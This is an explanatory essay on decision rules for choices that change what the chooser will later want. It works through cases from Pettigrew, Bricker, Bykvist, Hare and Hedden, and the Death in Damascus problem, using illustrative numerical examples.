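# Choices that change what the chooser will later want: decision rules based on lifetime aims

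## What does it mean for a choice to change the chooser's aims?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. The standard theory treats her wants as fixed. She considers how likely each outcome is and how much she wants it, then picks the option that does best on average. Some choices don't fit this theory because they change what the chooser will want afterwards. Philosophers have proposed rules for such choices that consider the wants a person has over her whole life, not just those she has when choosing. One difficulty with these rules is that the wants she is meant to judge by may depend on the choice she is judging.

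*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) describes Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job allows some self-direction, though she would mostly follow protocols that committees had written without her, and police work allows very little. If her values stay as they are, she will be content in conservation and frustrated in the police. But she knows that people's values tend to shift to fit their jobs. If she trains for the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and police work will then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

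Pettigrew cites research by the psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues on this kind of drift. He reads it as evidence that police training itself changes people's values, and not just that the police attract conformists. He returned to the problem in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate that shares its title with his book. His examples there are emigration and parenthood. Someone fairly indifferent to raising a child may come to care about the child more than almost anything else once it arrives.

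### Utility and aims

Comparing Aneri's two jobs precisely requires a measure of how much she wants each. Decision theorists call this measure utility. It assigns each outcome a number, which is higher the more she wants that outcome, all things considered. Utility doesn't measure pleasure or money, although she may well want both.

Only the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them are meaningful in Aneri's utilities. Pettigrew compares this to temperature. The number 20 is twice 10, but days at 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F, so the ratio depends on the scale. Similarly, doubling all of Aneri's utilities and adding one to each would leave her wants unchanged.

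Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, assigns these numbers to possible worlds, or complete ways things could go, because people want such varied things. A man may at once want steak for his next meal, wish that he had been in California instead of New Jersey at some past time, and hope that somebody will rocket his ashes to the moon. A ranking of complete histories can cover all of these desires. So an agent's *aims* at a time are what she wants then and how strongly, represented by a utility function over whole ways her life could go.

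Her *lifetime aims* combine the aims she has at all the times of one possible life. The obvious way to combine them is to add them up, but Bricker prefers an average, and his reason is a man with incurable cancer. The man can die at fifty or live through one more year of mental and physical decline, and he has always thought such a year worthless. Say that at every time he gives the shorter life 101 and the longer life 100. If we score each life by the aims he holds in it and add year by year, the longer life gets 51 × 100 = 5,100 and the shorter one 50 × 101 = 5,050. The year he never wanted wins, simply because it supplies one more year of scoring. Averages of 100 and 101 give the right answer. (Both methods assume that a given number stands for the same strength of wanting at every age, which is a large assumption and one that Bricker makes openly.)

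Pettigrew takes utilities to be real states of mind that come before a person's preferences among her options and explain them. Aneri's moderate liking for conformity is therefore distinct from the utilities she ought to use in making her decision, and the various rules are different accounts of how those utilities should depend on it. This view is his reply to the objection, which he credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing, that there is nothing to combine because Aneri's present aims already include whatever regard she has for her later ones. He agrees that the objection would succeed if utilities were just a way of summarising a person's preferences.

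### When do aims really change?

A person can change her mind about an option without changing her aims. Suppose Aneri discovers that conservation officers spend most of their week filling in forms. She will probably think less of the job, but only because she has learned that it would give her little of what she already wanted.

A change in what a person enjoys can also look like a change in aims when it isn't one. On Mondays Pettigrew likes lemon sorbet and on Fridays he likes dark chocolate ice cream, and a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday. He should clearly ask for the chocolate, because he wants the pleasure of eating something nice on both days and only the flavour that provides it changes. The same goes for his example of Erik, who can pay £50 now for a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. Erik would love the trip today, but he probably wouldn't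 enjoy riding a rollercoaster with a ninety-year-old body.

To explain every apparent change of aims this way, one would have to find something that Aneri values equally before and after her training, and the only plausible candidate is "getting what I prefer at the time". Pettigrew thinks that this puts too much weight on satisfying preferences in the moment. His counterexample is Chinara, who will badly want to have written a novel while she is writing it, but will stop caring once it exists. If all that counts is getting what she wants at the moment she wants it, she gets nothing from the project at any point and ought not to start. Yet it seems sensible to work for years towards something one values throughout the work. Chinara's aims concern her life as a whole, and they do change.

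Bricker also distinguishes wants that hold only on condition that they last from wants without that condition. In his example of the conditional kind, he is ordering an enormous dinner in a restaurant and wants dessert after it, though by then he will be too full to want any. Presumably he doesn't now prefer a life in which the dessert arrives anyway. He wants dessert only if he will still want it when it comes. Once we compare complete lives, including his later appetite, his present and later selves agree that dessert he doesn't want is no use to him, so the conflict between them is only apparent.

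Bricker's dying author is a different case. His one passion throughout his life has been to write a masterpiece and become famous for it after his death. As soon as he finishes the book, he is struck by a deadly disease. The only choice left to him is whether to send the manuscript to a publisher or keep it back, in which case nobody will ever find it. Now, on calm reflection, he finds that he no longer cares about posthumous fame and would prefer not to publish.

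If his earlier wants were like the wish for dessert, they lapsed when he stopped having them, and he can withhold the book without going against any of them. Bricker finds this very unlikely. If somebody had asked the young author whether an altered later self should decide the fate of his life's work, he would have answered "definitely not!" He wanted the book published whether or not he went on wanting it. So his earlier and later aims really do conflict over which of two lives is better, and redescribing them carefully will not remove the conflict.

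### Which wants should count?

An agent whose aims at different times disagree can respond in three broad ways. She can follow the present-aim rule, which is simple and counts only her aims at the moment of choice. She can count her present and future aims but not her past ones, which Bricker calls future-directed prudence. Or she can count the aims of her whole life, including past ones, which is the view Bricker develops. He has in mind people like the man who achieves every goal he set in his youth but looks back on them all with disgust in old age. His life went perfectly by his youthful aims but was a waste by his later ones. Bricker thinks neither verdict is enough by itself to judge the whole life.

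For Aneri, Pettigrew supplies some illustrative numbers. They show how much she values each career, at each stage, in the life where she takes it up. (He makes the later leap much bigger here than the "slightly better" of his original story.)

| Life | Past Aneri | Aneri now | Later Aneri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If Aneri goes by her present aims, conservation scores higher, 6 to 2. If she averages her present and future aims equally, police work scores higher, 10 to 6, and it still does if she includes her past aims, by about 7.3 to 6. But she needn't weight them equally. Pettigrew calculates that she should join the police only if her later police self gets more than a quarter of the total weight, because (6 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2) = 1/4. He thinks it is often reasonable to give less weight to later selves whose values are far from one's present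 ones. Otherwise it becomes too easy to abandon what one cares about for something easier to satisfy, and people who do that are often accused of selling out.

Counting the past changes the result in the author's case, though not in Aneri's. His present aims favor withholding the manuscript, and future-directed prudence gives the same answer because he has almost no future left. Once his earlier decades count, his last-minute change of heart has to be weighed against a lifetime of wanting the opposite. Bricker insists that the strength of a want matters as well as its duration, but on a plain average the final want would have to be extraordinarily strong to outweigh the earlier one.

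### The case for temporal neutrality

The classic argument for counting wants that an agent doesn't have now starts from her good rather than her wants. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) took it to be self-evident "that Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". He allowed that a person may prefer a present good because it is more certain, and that a week ten years from now may matter more than this week if she will then have a greater capacity for happiness. But he denied that the date itself is a reason to give a good more or less weight. He noted that the principle doesn't depend on identifying a person's good with pleasure, since it applies on any view that treats her good as a whole whose parts fall at different times in her life.

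This is temporal neutrality, and it is intuitively appealing. In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) asks whether anything more than intuition supports it, since it requires sacrifices that need justifying, such as preventive dental care. The traditional justification is compensation, since the person who sits in the dentist's chair is the same person who later has good teeth. Someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's benefit isn't compensated in this way. That would explain how one could accept trade-offs within a life and still object, as John Rawls and Robert Nozick did, to utilitarian trade-offs between lives.

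Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) by thinking about reasons. In his example, which Piper's chapter *Nagel's Internalism* retells, someone is going to Italy on holiday. The trip gives her a reason to speak Italian when she gets there and a reason to learn it now. For Nagel, real reasons are timeless in this way. If reasons came only from present desires, a person could have reason today to start bringing about something that she foresees having reason to prevent tomorrow, which Nagel found absurd. He thought that ignoring one's foreseeable reasons meant treating one's future self as less real than one's present self.

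None of this settles what Aneri should do. Sidgwick's principle concerns when a good arrives, and the traveller presumably still wants to be understood when she reaches Rome. Bricker goes further and holds that a person's *wants* count equally whenever she has them, even when they contradict one another. He reasons that if prudence means looking at a life from no particular moment within it, then the author's youthful wants have a claim alongside his final one. But the appeal to compensation looks weaker here than in the dentist case. Aneri is compensated once she is a police officer, but with a life that she rates at 2 when she chooses. And if the manuscript stays in a drawer, nothing later compensates the young man who wrote it. Someone could consistently accept neutrality about goods and still doubt it about wants.

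### The circularity problem

If we accept neutrality about wants anyway, the natural advice to Aneri is to do whatever best satisfies her lifetime aims. Bricker objects that this advice is circular. In choosing what to do, an agent is also partly "deciding who he will become", and so which lifetime aims he will have. Aneri therefore can't first identify her lifetime aims and then act on them, because her act helps to create them. Each of her options has its own *possible later self*, which is Aneri as she would be after that choice, with the aims she would then have. (The term leaves open whether she would, strictly speaking, be the same person.)

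In Pettigrew's example, which career the chooser's lifetime aims favour can depend on which one she picks. If she joins the police, her successive ratings of police work are 2, 2 and 18, which average about 7.3. Her ratings of conservation are 6, 6 and whatever she would give it as a seasoned officer, which Pettigrew doesn't specify. If that last rating is below 10, conservation averages less than 7.3, and her lifetime aims favour the police. If she goes into conservation instead, her values never change, so she rates conservation at 6 and police work at 2 throughout, and her lifetime aims favour conservation.

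Both calculations are correct, and each is about a life she could have. Bricker argues that a theory can help her before she chooses only if it lets her compare the aims each option would leave her with and how far the resulting life would satisfy them. He considers how to make this comparison one of the chief problems for an analysis of prudence.

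## How can the right choice depend on which choice is made?

When we judge both of Aneri's careers by the lifetime aims she has in one of her possible lives, we are following a decision rule. Under this rule, an act is right if it ranks at least as high as every alternative by the lifetime aims the agent has if she does that act. We can call this the *single-standard rule*, because it judges all the options by one set of aims. Bricker states it for whole lives, as Analysis 1, but rejects it in favour of another rule.

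Suppose there are two options, a and b. Let U_a stand for the lifetime aims she has if she does a, and U_b for those she has if she does b. Then U_a(b) is the score that the first set of aims gives to the life in which she does b instead. The rule consists of two tests:

- a is right if U_a(a) is at least as great as U_a(b).
- b is right if U_b(b) is at least as great as U_b(a).

If the choice doesn't change her aims, U_a and U_b are the same, and the option with the higher score passes while the other fails. But if U_a and U_b differ, we can't infer the result of one test from the result of the other, so both options may pass, or neither.

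It's easy to arrive at this rule without noticing. It seems obvious that someone has chosen well if her life satisfies her aims better than any other life would have, but Bricker points out that "her aims" is ambiguous. If I say that I would miss my neighbours if I moved to Lyon, I mean the neighbours I have now. If I say that my neighbours there would speak French, I mean the ones I would have after moving. Similarly, "her aims" can mean the aims she actually has, held fixed as we compare lives, or the aims she would have in each life. The fixed reading gives the single-standard rule and the shifting one gives the matched rule, and the two rules can reach different verdicts on the cases below.

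The cases below are simplified in two ways to keep them manageable. First, each option leads to a single complete life. In reality, someone who marries may later divorce, and Bricker pictures an agent's possible lives as a tree that branches wherever she could have acted differently, so one act usually leaves many branches open. Second, the verdicts concern how the agent's life would in fact turn out. For Bricker, the prudent act is the one that would turn out best for her, whether or not she can know which act that is.

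### The four patterns

Leaving ties aside, the two tests can come out in four ways.

| Her lifetime aims if she does a | Her lifetime aims if she does b | Is a right if she does it? | Is b right if she does it? | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| favour a | favour a | Yes | No | Agreement on a |
| favour b | favour b | No | Yes | Agreement on b |
| favour a | favour b | Yes | Yes | Self-reinforcing |
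| favour b | favour a | No | No | Self-frustrating |

The names of the last two patterns come from Hare and Hedden's *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015). The rule only requires an act to rank at least as high as the alternative, so a tie counts in the act's favour.

A choice can change someone's aims a good deal and still belong in one of the first two rows, because the strange patterns arise only when the choice changes the *order* in which they rank their options. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) gives an example of a person choosing between two lives. If she leads the first, she scores the first life 10 and the second 5. If she leads the second, she scores them 20 and 10. Her wants are twice as strong in the second life, but she prefers the first life either way.

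The table shows whether each act is right on the supposition that she does it, and those verdicts don't depend on which act she chooses. In a self-frustrating case, neither act is right on that supposition, and this is true before she does anything. But what she should have done by the lifetime aims she ends up with does depend on her choice. It is always the act she did in a self-reinforcing case, and always the one she didn't do in a self-frustrating case. Bykvist separates these two ways of defining a right option, and notes that the first avoids shifting verdicts but often leaves no right option.

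### Neither option is right: marriage and the novel

In the best-known self-frustrating case, from *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what someone should do when she knows she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. In a later paper, he explains why she might have these preferences. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage that her own doesn't live up to. If she stays single, her standards will be less exacting, and marriage will look better to her than single life.

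The numbers below for her are made up, as are all the later scores for marriage, the novel and Wyoming. For now, the aims she has after choosing will stand for her lifetime aims as a whole. Bykvist makes a similar simplification, assuming that a person has each attitude at the same strength throughout any one life.

| | Her score for marriage | Her score for single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | 4 | 6 |
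| If she stays single | 8 | 5 |

If she marries, marriage scores 4 and single life scores 6, so marrying is wrong under the rule. If she stays single, single life scores 5 and marriage scores 8, so staying single is wrong too, and she has no third option.

Each verdict compares two numbers in the same row. If we multiplied everything in the top row by ten, so that she scores marriage at 40 and single life at 60 if she marries, marrying would still be wrong. The rule therefore doesn't need to compare how strongly her different possible later selves want things.

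She needn't be unhappy, either. Bykvist gives numbers for a case of this type, where a positive score means that she likes a life, a negative score that she dislikes it and zero that she is neutral. One possible later self scores her own life at −2 and the alternative at 0. The other scores her own life at 6 and the alternative at 8. The second likes her life, but she still chose wrongly by the single-standard rule.

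Each of the woman's possible later selves has a coherent ranking, but the rankings differ, so thinking things through wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Bykvist considers whether better information would bring the rankings into line. Perhaps if the single woman fully understood that she wouldn't like being married once she was, she would stop wanting it. He thinks this works for wants that hold only on condition that they last, like Bricker's wish for dessert, and he guesses that many people now see marriage this way. It doesn't work for ideals. If someone values marriage because she believes it is sacred, that belief gives her no reason to value it less if she would later stop wanting it. Bykvist also wants to be honest and healthy even in a future where he has become dishonest and lazy and no longer wants to be honest or healthy, and more information about that future wouldn't change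 his mind.

We could guarantee agreement by counting only the wants she would have if she knew everything about what is valuable and cared about nothing else. But then, as Bykvist says, her wants make no difference to what is good for her, which depends entirely on what is valuable.

The problem arises even if wants are not all that matter. On some views, a life is good only if it is objectively worthwhile and the person living it endorses it. Suppose that married and single life are equally worthwhile for her, and that her preferences break the tie. We would still have to decide whether to use the preferences she has if she marries or those she has if she doesn't.

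In the marriage case, both options may change her a little. A case from Pettigrew shows that the right choice can depend on which choice is made even when only one option changes the chooser. Cheragh has had an idea for a great novel for five years and is deciding whether to write it. If she does, her literary standards will rise, the novel will fall short of them, and she'll wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she'll keep her current standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

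| | Her score for writing the novel | Her score for not writing it |
|---|---|---|
| If she writes it | 3 | 5 |
| If she doesn't write it | 7 | 4 |

By the single-standard rule, writing is wrong if Cheragh writes (3 against 5 for not writing), and not writing is wrong if she doesn't (4 against 7 for writing). The bottom row shows her present aims, which favour writing. The problem arises only because writing would change her aims.

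### Both options are right: Wyoming and New York

Bricker describes a would-be philosopher who has received only one job offer, a teaching post in the Black Hills of northeastern Wyoming. His alternative is to give up professional philosophy and drive a taxi in New York City. He now can't stand the idea of country living, and he ranks any life in which he freely chooses Wyoming near the bottom. If he stays in New York, he will go on thinking so. But if he goes, he will soon prefer the lowing of cattle to the honking of horns, and a rodeo to a symphony. He'll be far more satisfied with his life there than he would have been driving a taxi.

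| | His score for Wyoming | His score for New York |
|---|---|---|
| If he goes to Wyoming | 9 | 3 |
| If he stays in New York | 1 | 4 |

Going is right if he goes, because 9 is more than 3, and staying is right if he stays, because 4 is more than 1. Bricker points out that by this rule the taxi driver was prudent to turn Wyoming down. With these numbers, the philosopher in Wyoming is prudent by the same rule.

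The large difference between 9 and 4 does not affect either verdict, because the two scores come from different rows and the single-standard rule never compares scores across rows. A reader may well feel that the difference should matter, and that a man who could have a life he would rate at 9 has some reason to prefer it to one he would rate at 4.

Bykvist describes a similar case, in which a philosopher must choose between a teaching position in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. If he went to Oxford, he would have no taste for playing intricate polska tunes, but in Sweden he would prefer the fiddling. If we judge by whichever aims he ends up with, then, in Bykvist's words, "the philosopher's life is best for you only if you become a philosopher".

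Bykvist's numbers for this sort of case are more mixed than Bricker's description. One possible later self is neutral about his own life, at 0, and dislikes the alternative, at −2. The other likes both lives, with his own at 8 and the alternative at 6. Both choices pass the test. So an act can be right by the single-standard rule even if the agent would be neutral about the life it leads to, as long as he would feel worse about the alternative.

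### Three options

Most people have more than two options, and adding a third can produce a self-frustrating case in an unexpected way. Bykvist gives three sets of rankings, which we can apply to someone choosing between jobs A, B and C:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| If she takes A | C | A | B |
| If she takes B | A | B | C |
| If she takes C | B | C | A |

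Suppose first that only A and B are available. She prefers A to B whichever she takes, so A is right and B is wrong, and there's nothing odd about that. The same goes for the other two pairs, where she prefers B to C and C to A.

With all three jobs available, though, every option is wrong. If she takes A, she would rather have C; if she takes B, she would rather have A; and if she takes C, she would rather have B. Checking the options for conflict two at a time would not reveal this.

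Bykvist uses these rankings for a different purpose. It seems plausible that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, then the first life is better for her. Applied to each pair of lives, this principle implies that A is better for her than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. This is a cycle, even though none of her individual rankings contains one.

### Aims that the choice doesn't change

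So far we have scored the options without counting the aims a person has before and during the choice, which are the same whichever option she takes. Counting them can make the strange patterns disappear.

The woman who is thinking about marriage might now be keen on it, scoring marriage at 9 and single life at 5. In this example, her present aims get half the weight in her lifetime aims, and her later aims get the other half.

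| | Marriage | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| Her lifetime aims if she marries | (9 + 4) ÷ 2 = 6.5 | (5 + 6) ÷ 2 = 5.5 |
| Her lifetime aims if she stays single | (9 + 8) ÷ 2 = 8.5 | (5 + 5) ÷ 2 = 5 |

Marriage now wins in both rows, so marrying is right and staying single is wrong. Her feelings after the wedding are just as they were before, and she'll still wish that she were single. But her present enthusiasm is strong enough to outweigh that later wish in the average. (Averaging brings back Bricker's assumption that her wants at different ages share a common scale.)

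Marrying can be right even if her present aims get less than half the weight. Her present aims favour marriage by 4 points, and the aims she would have as a married woman favour single life by 2. If w is the weight on her present aims, then in the life where she marries, her lifetime aims favour marriage when 4w is greater than 2(1 − w), which means when w is more than a third. At exactly a third the two options tie, which is still enough to make marrying right. Below a third, the case is self-frustrating again.

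How strongly she now wants to marry also matters. If she only slightly prefers marriage, at 6 to 5, then equal weights give marriage 5 and single life 5.5 in the life where she marries, so the case remains self-frustrating. If she has no present preference, it remains so unless her present aims get all the weight. More generally, the unchanged aims support the same option in both lives. In a self-frustrating case, this reduces the conflict in one life and increases it in the other. The case remains self-frustrating only if the changed aims outweigh the unchanged ones in the life where the two disagree.

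For Cheragh, the unchanged aims favour writing by 7 to 4. If they get half the weight, her lifetime aims if she writes favour writing by 5 to 4.5, so she should write the novel. This conclusion holds only if she gives her present aims at least two fifths of the weight.

This dependence is harder to remove in the Wyoming case. Suppose the philosopher's present aims are the same as those he would have as a taxi driver, with New York at 4 and Wyoming at 1. If his present and later aims get equal weight, then in the life where he goes, Wyoming averages 5 and New York 3.5, so whichever choice he makes is still the right one. New York is the right choice in both lives only if his present aims get more than two thirds of the weight. Bricker in effect rules this out by stipulating that the man's attitude to country living changes so much that he is satisfied with Wyoming by his *lifetime* preferences.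 This is a stronger assumption than that he will be happy once he gets there.

Cheragh and the philosopher each have one option that would leave their aims unchanged, so we can tell in advance which option their present aims favour. In a self-reinforcing case, an agent must already favour the option that leaves her aims unchanged, so giving extra weight to her present aims supports staying as she is. In a self-frustrating case, she must already favour the option that would change her aims, so the same extra weight supports the change. Someone who cares a great deal about her present aims can therefore have good reason to do something that will alter them.

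Pettigrew's Aneri shows the same effect. Her case was self-reinforcing only if she would rate conservation below 10 as a seasoned officer. Suppose she would rate it 12. She would still prefer police work by then, rating it 18. But her ratings over her whole life in the police would average 8 for conservation and about 7.3 for police work, because she would rate conservation higher for the first two stages. Conservation therefore has the higher average in both possible lives, even though she would end up preferring police work if she joined the police.

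If every year of life counts equally, the result also depends on the agent's age when she chooses, even if her wants are the same. Suppose the woman considering marriage will live to eighty and, for simplicity, has held her present view of it since birth. If she chooses at forty, her unchanged aims get half the weight and marriage is right, as in the last table. If she chooses at twenty, they get only a quarter. Marrying is then wrong, because in the life where she marries, marriage averages 5.25 and single life 5.75. Staying single is also wrong, because in the life where she stays single, marriage averages 8.25 and single life 5.

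This calculation counts her past aims. What Bricker calls future-directed prudence excludes them, so her only unchanged aims are those she has from the moment of choice until her views shift. Suppose she chooses at forty and changes her mind a year later. Her unchanged aims then cover only one of her remaining forty years. In the life where she marries, marriage averages about 4.1 and single life about 6, and neither option is right. So someone who ignores her past aims will run into self-frustrating cases that she would have avoided by counting them, unless she gives her present aims much more weight than their share of the time.

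## What happens while the agent is still deciding?

If an agent's possible later selves disagree, the single-standard rule can't guide her before she chooses, because she doesn't yet know whose aims to use. Bricker concludes that the rule would be useless to her at the time of acting.

We could instead ask what she ought to do given what she believes, whether or not it would turn out best. Hare and Hedden illustrate the difference with a hungry party guest whose host offers her delicious-looking hors d'oeuvres that, unknown to her, contain a lethal strain of botulism. In one sense she ought to leave them alone, but in another, which philosophers call the subjective "ought", she ought to eat them.

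The guest is ignorant about the food, whereas the woman considering marriage may know exactly what each life would be like and how it would change her, and still be unsure which she will choose. Bricker thinks it "more or less routine" to extend his analysis to risk by adding probabilities for chance events, but it's less obvious how to handle an agent's uncertainty about her own decision.

### Averaging over the aims she may come to have

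The *expected-aims rule* treats this uncertainty like any other. The agent weights each set of aims she may come to have by how likely she now thinks the choice that would produce it. She then ranks all her options by that one average. Let p be her confidence that she will do a, on a scale from 0 to 1. With U_a and U_b as before:

- a scores p × U_a(a) + (1 − p) × U_b(a).
- b scores p × U_a(b) + (1 − p) × U_b(b).

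Subtracting the second line from the first, a beats b when

p[U_a(a) − U_a(b)] + (1 − p)[U_b(a) − U_b(b)] > 0.

The first bracket is her preference for a over b if she does a, and the second is her preference for a over b if she does b.

The made-up scores from the marriage and Wyoming cases illustrate this. If the woman marries, she prefers single life by 2, and if she stays single, she prefers marriage by 3. If p is her confidence that she will marry, marriage beats single life when −2p + 3(1 − p) is positive, which is when p is below 0.6. The philosopher prefers Wyoming by 6 if he goes and New York by 3 if he stays. If p is now his confidence that he will go, Wyoming beats New York when 6p − 3(1 − p) is positive, which is when p is above 1/3.

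| Confidence in marrying, or in going to Wyoming | Marriage | Single life | Wyoming | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

Both cases show that what an agent ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. Hare and Hedden call this *decision dependence*.

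A choice can change someone's aims without producing this effect. In Bykvist's example, a person prefers the first of two lives by 5 if she leads it and by 10 if she leads the second, so she should choose the first at any value of p. The ranking can reverse only if the two brackets have opposite signs, as they do in self-reinforcing and self-frustrating cases.

Under the expected-aims rule, the strength of her wants also matters. Multiplying the married woman's scores by ten, which made no difference under the single-standard rule, lowers the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.13, because even a small chance of having such strong wants counts heavily in the average. The expected-aims rule therefore needs a common unit for the wants of different possible later selves.

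The thresholds also shift if we count the aims that the choice leaves unchanged. If the woman already wants marriage enough for it to be the better option in both lives, she should marry no matter how confident she is. Giving the philosopher's present aims half the weight raises his threshold from a third to two thirds.

### How her confidence moves

The woman's confidence that she will marry may well change as she deliberates. Suppose she starts at 0.2, where marriage scores 7.2 and single life 5.2. She leans towards marrying, and because she usually acts on her conclusions, she becomes more confident that she will marry. But marriage's lead shrinks as her confidence grows. If her confidence reaches 0.8, single life is ahead by a point and she starts to lean back. If she adjusts in small enough steps, she will settle at 0.6, where both options score 5.6 and she has no reason to lean either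 way. If she adjusts in large jumps, she may keep swinging from one side to the other.

The philosopher's two options are also equal at his threshold, at about 3.7 each, but he is unlikely to stay there. If his confidence that he will go to Wyoming is 0.4, Wyoming is slightly ahead, so he leans towards it, which puts it further ahead. At 0.3, New York is slightly ahead, and he leans towards New York in the same way. Two philosophers with the same job offers and the same possible later selves could therefore end up in different places, one in Wyoming and the other in New York, only because the first started out slightly more confident that he would go to Wyoming.

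These movements depend on the agent noticing which option is ahead and becoming more confident that she will choose it, which isn't part of the rule. An agent who expected to ignore her own conclusions would have no reason to revise p.

### Death in Damascus

Decision theorists had already found this instability in problems where nobody's aims change. The classic example comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978). A traveller in the desert between Damascus and Aleppo learns that Death is coming for her. Death works from an appointment book, which he wrote weeks in advance and which almost certainly names the city she will go to. Nothing she does now can change the entry.

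In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco works through the case with a value of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. Suppose the traveller begins 60% confident that the book says Damascus. Going to Aleppo then has an expected value of 6 and going to Damascus 4, so she sets out for Aleppo. But as she walks, she becomes more confident that she will arrive there, and therefore that the book says Aleppo, which lowers the expected value of going there. Going to either city has an expected value of about 10 × (1 − her confidence that she will go there), so the two options are equal when she is equally confident of each.

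This calculation follows causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about. Its main rival, evidential decision theory, values an act by what you would expect on learning that you had done it. Fusco illustrates the difference with a Rolex. Learning that I own one is evidence that I'm rich, but buying one makes me poorer. Since the traveller can't change what's in the book, a causal theorist uses the same probabilities for its entries when assessing both cities. Those probabilities still depend on where the traveller thinks she will go.

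Fusco also describes a case that works like Wyoming. You live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. Yesterday a very good predictor left $10 for you in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to travel. If p is your confidence that you will travel, the trip is worth 15p and staying is worth 10(1 − p), so the trip is worth more only when p is above 0.4.

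In another version, the predictor put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and you can collect an extra $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. As you lean towards going, you become less confident that you have the $20, but going is worth $5 more than staying however confident you are. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories. It resembles Bykvist's pair of lives, where p affects the scores but not which life scores higher.

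The formulas for Damascus and marriage are alike, but the traveller's aim, to survive, never changes. She is missing a fact that Death wrote down weeks ago, and her leanings are evidence about it. If the woman considering marriage knows how each choice would change her, she isn't missing any such fact. Her leanings are evidence only about what she will choose, and so about the aims she will have as a result.

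### Choices that still look best once made

The decision theorist Richard Jeffrey proposed a further test for problems of this kind. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives when the agent supposes they have finally decided on it. Neither city is ratifiable for the traveller, because deciding on one makes the other look better. In the first New Jersey case, both options are ratifiable.

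We can apply the same test to the expected-aims rule. If the agent supposes that she has finally decided on a, then p is 1 and the second bracket drops out. So a is ratifiable when U_a(a) is at least as great as U_a(b), which is the single-standard rule's test for a. Setting p to 0 gives that rule's test for b. Neither option is therefore ratifiable in the marriage case, and both are in the Wyoming case. If we required choices to be ratifiable, we would get the same results that left the undecided woman without guidance.

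Joyce (2009) sets out a strong and a weak principle that would rule out unratifiable choices. On the strong principle, you can't rationally choose an act if you know you will regret it once you choose it. On the weak one, this holds only if there is an alternative you wouldn't regret. The strong principle leaves the traveller with no rational choice, while the weak one leaves her free to go to either city. The same is true of the woman considering marriage, if we count the wife's wish that she were single as regret.

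But the two regrets have different causes. When the traveller decides on Aleppo, she gets bad news about the book, and she regrets her decision while still having the wants that led her to make it. The wife has learned nothing new, but she regrets marrying because her standards have changed. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) argues that a rational person shouldn't be able to foresee regretting her decisions, and he turns this into a principle called Desire Reflection. By his account, standard causal decision theory satisfies the principle and standard evidential decision theory doesn't. In a note to the published version, he adds that the principle doesn't rule out foreseeable changes in taste. So the woman can expect to regret marrying without violating it.

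### Deliberation as a search for equilibrium

The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave the standard account of how an agent should deliberate when the value of her options depends on her predictions. As Fusco describes it, the agent first works out the value of the status quo, which is the average value of her options, weighted by how confident she is that she will choose each one. She then becomes slightly more confident that she will choose the options that beat this average and slightly less confident about those that fall below it, and recalculates. Fusco cites theorems showing that such processes end at a point where recalculating changes nothing. Under the expected-aims rule, this gradual process takes the woman to a confidence of 0.6 and the philosopher to certainty one way or the other.

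Your final choice can depend on how confident you are in each option at the start. If you are 25% confident of taking the bus to Secaucus in the first New Jersey case, going is worth $3.75 and staying is worth $7.50, so you end up certain of staying and collecting $10. Fusco favours a more permissive version of the theory, on which you may let your confidence in going rise even though the value of the status quo first falls from about $6.60 to $6 before climbing to $15. That would permit you to take the bus but not require it.

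Her proposal has some appeal in the Wyoming case too. A philosopher who starts at 0.2 will follow his inclination, take a taxi and end up with a life he scores at 4, but if he let himself warm to Wyoming for long enough, he would end up with a life he scores at 9. However, $15 is more than $10 by your own unchanging standard, while the 9 and the 4 come from possible later selves with different standards. The philosopher therefore needs some further reason to count the life scored at 9 as better.

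Arntzenius and David Wallace gave another account, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision split between the options. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) argues that in many cases their account depends on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities. He tentatively prefers an alternative by Joyce.

Apart from that objection, a mixed decision would help the woman less than it might help the traveller. If the traveller could toss a coin that Death hadn't foreseen, she would have an even chance of surviving. If the woman used a device with a 60% chance of choosing marriage, she would still end up either married, in a life she scores at 4, or single, in a life she scores at 5, which averages 4.4. The 5.6 that both options score at her equilibrium is higher only because it includes the 8 she would give marriage if she were single and the 6 she would give single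 life if she were married. Bykvist holds that how someone would have felt about a life if she had never led it is irrelevant to what she prudentially ought to do. If he is right, the woman shouldn't use either of those scores.

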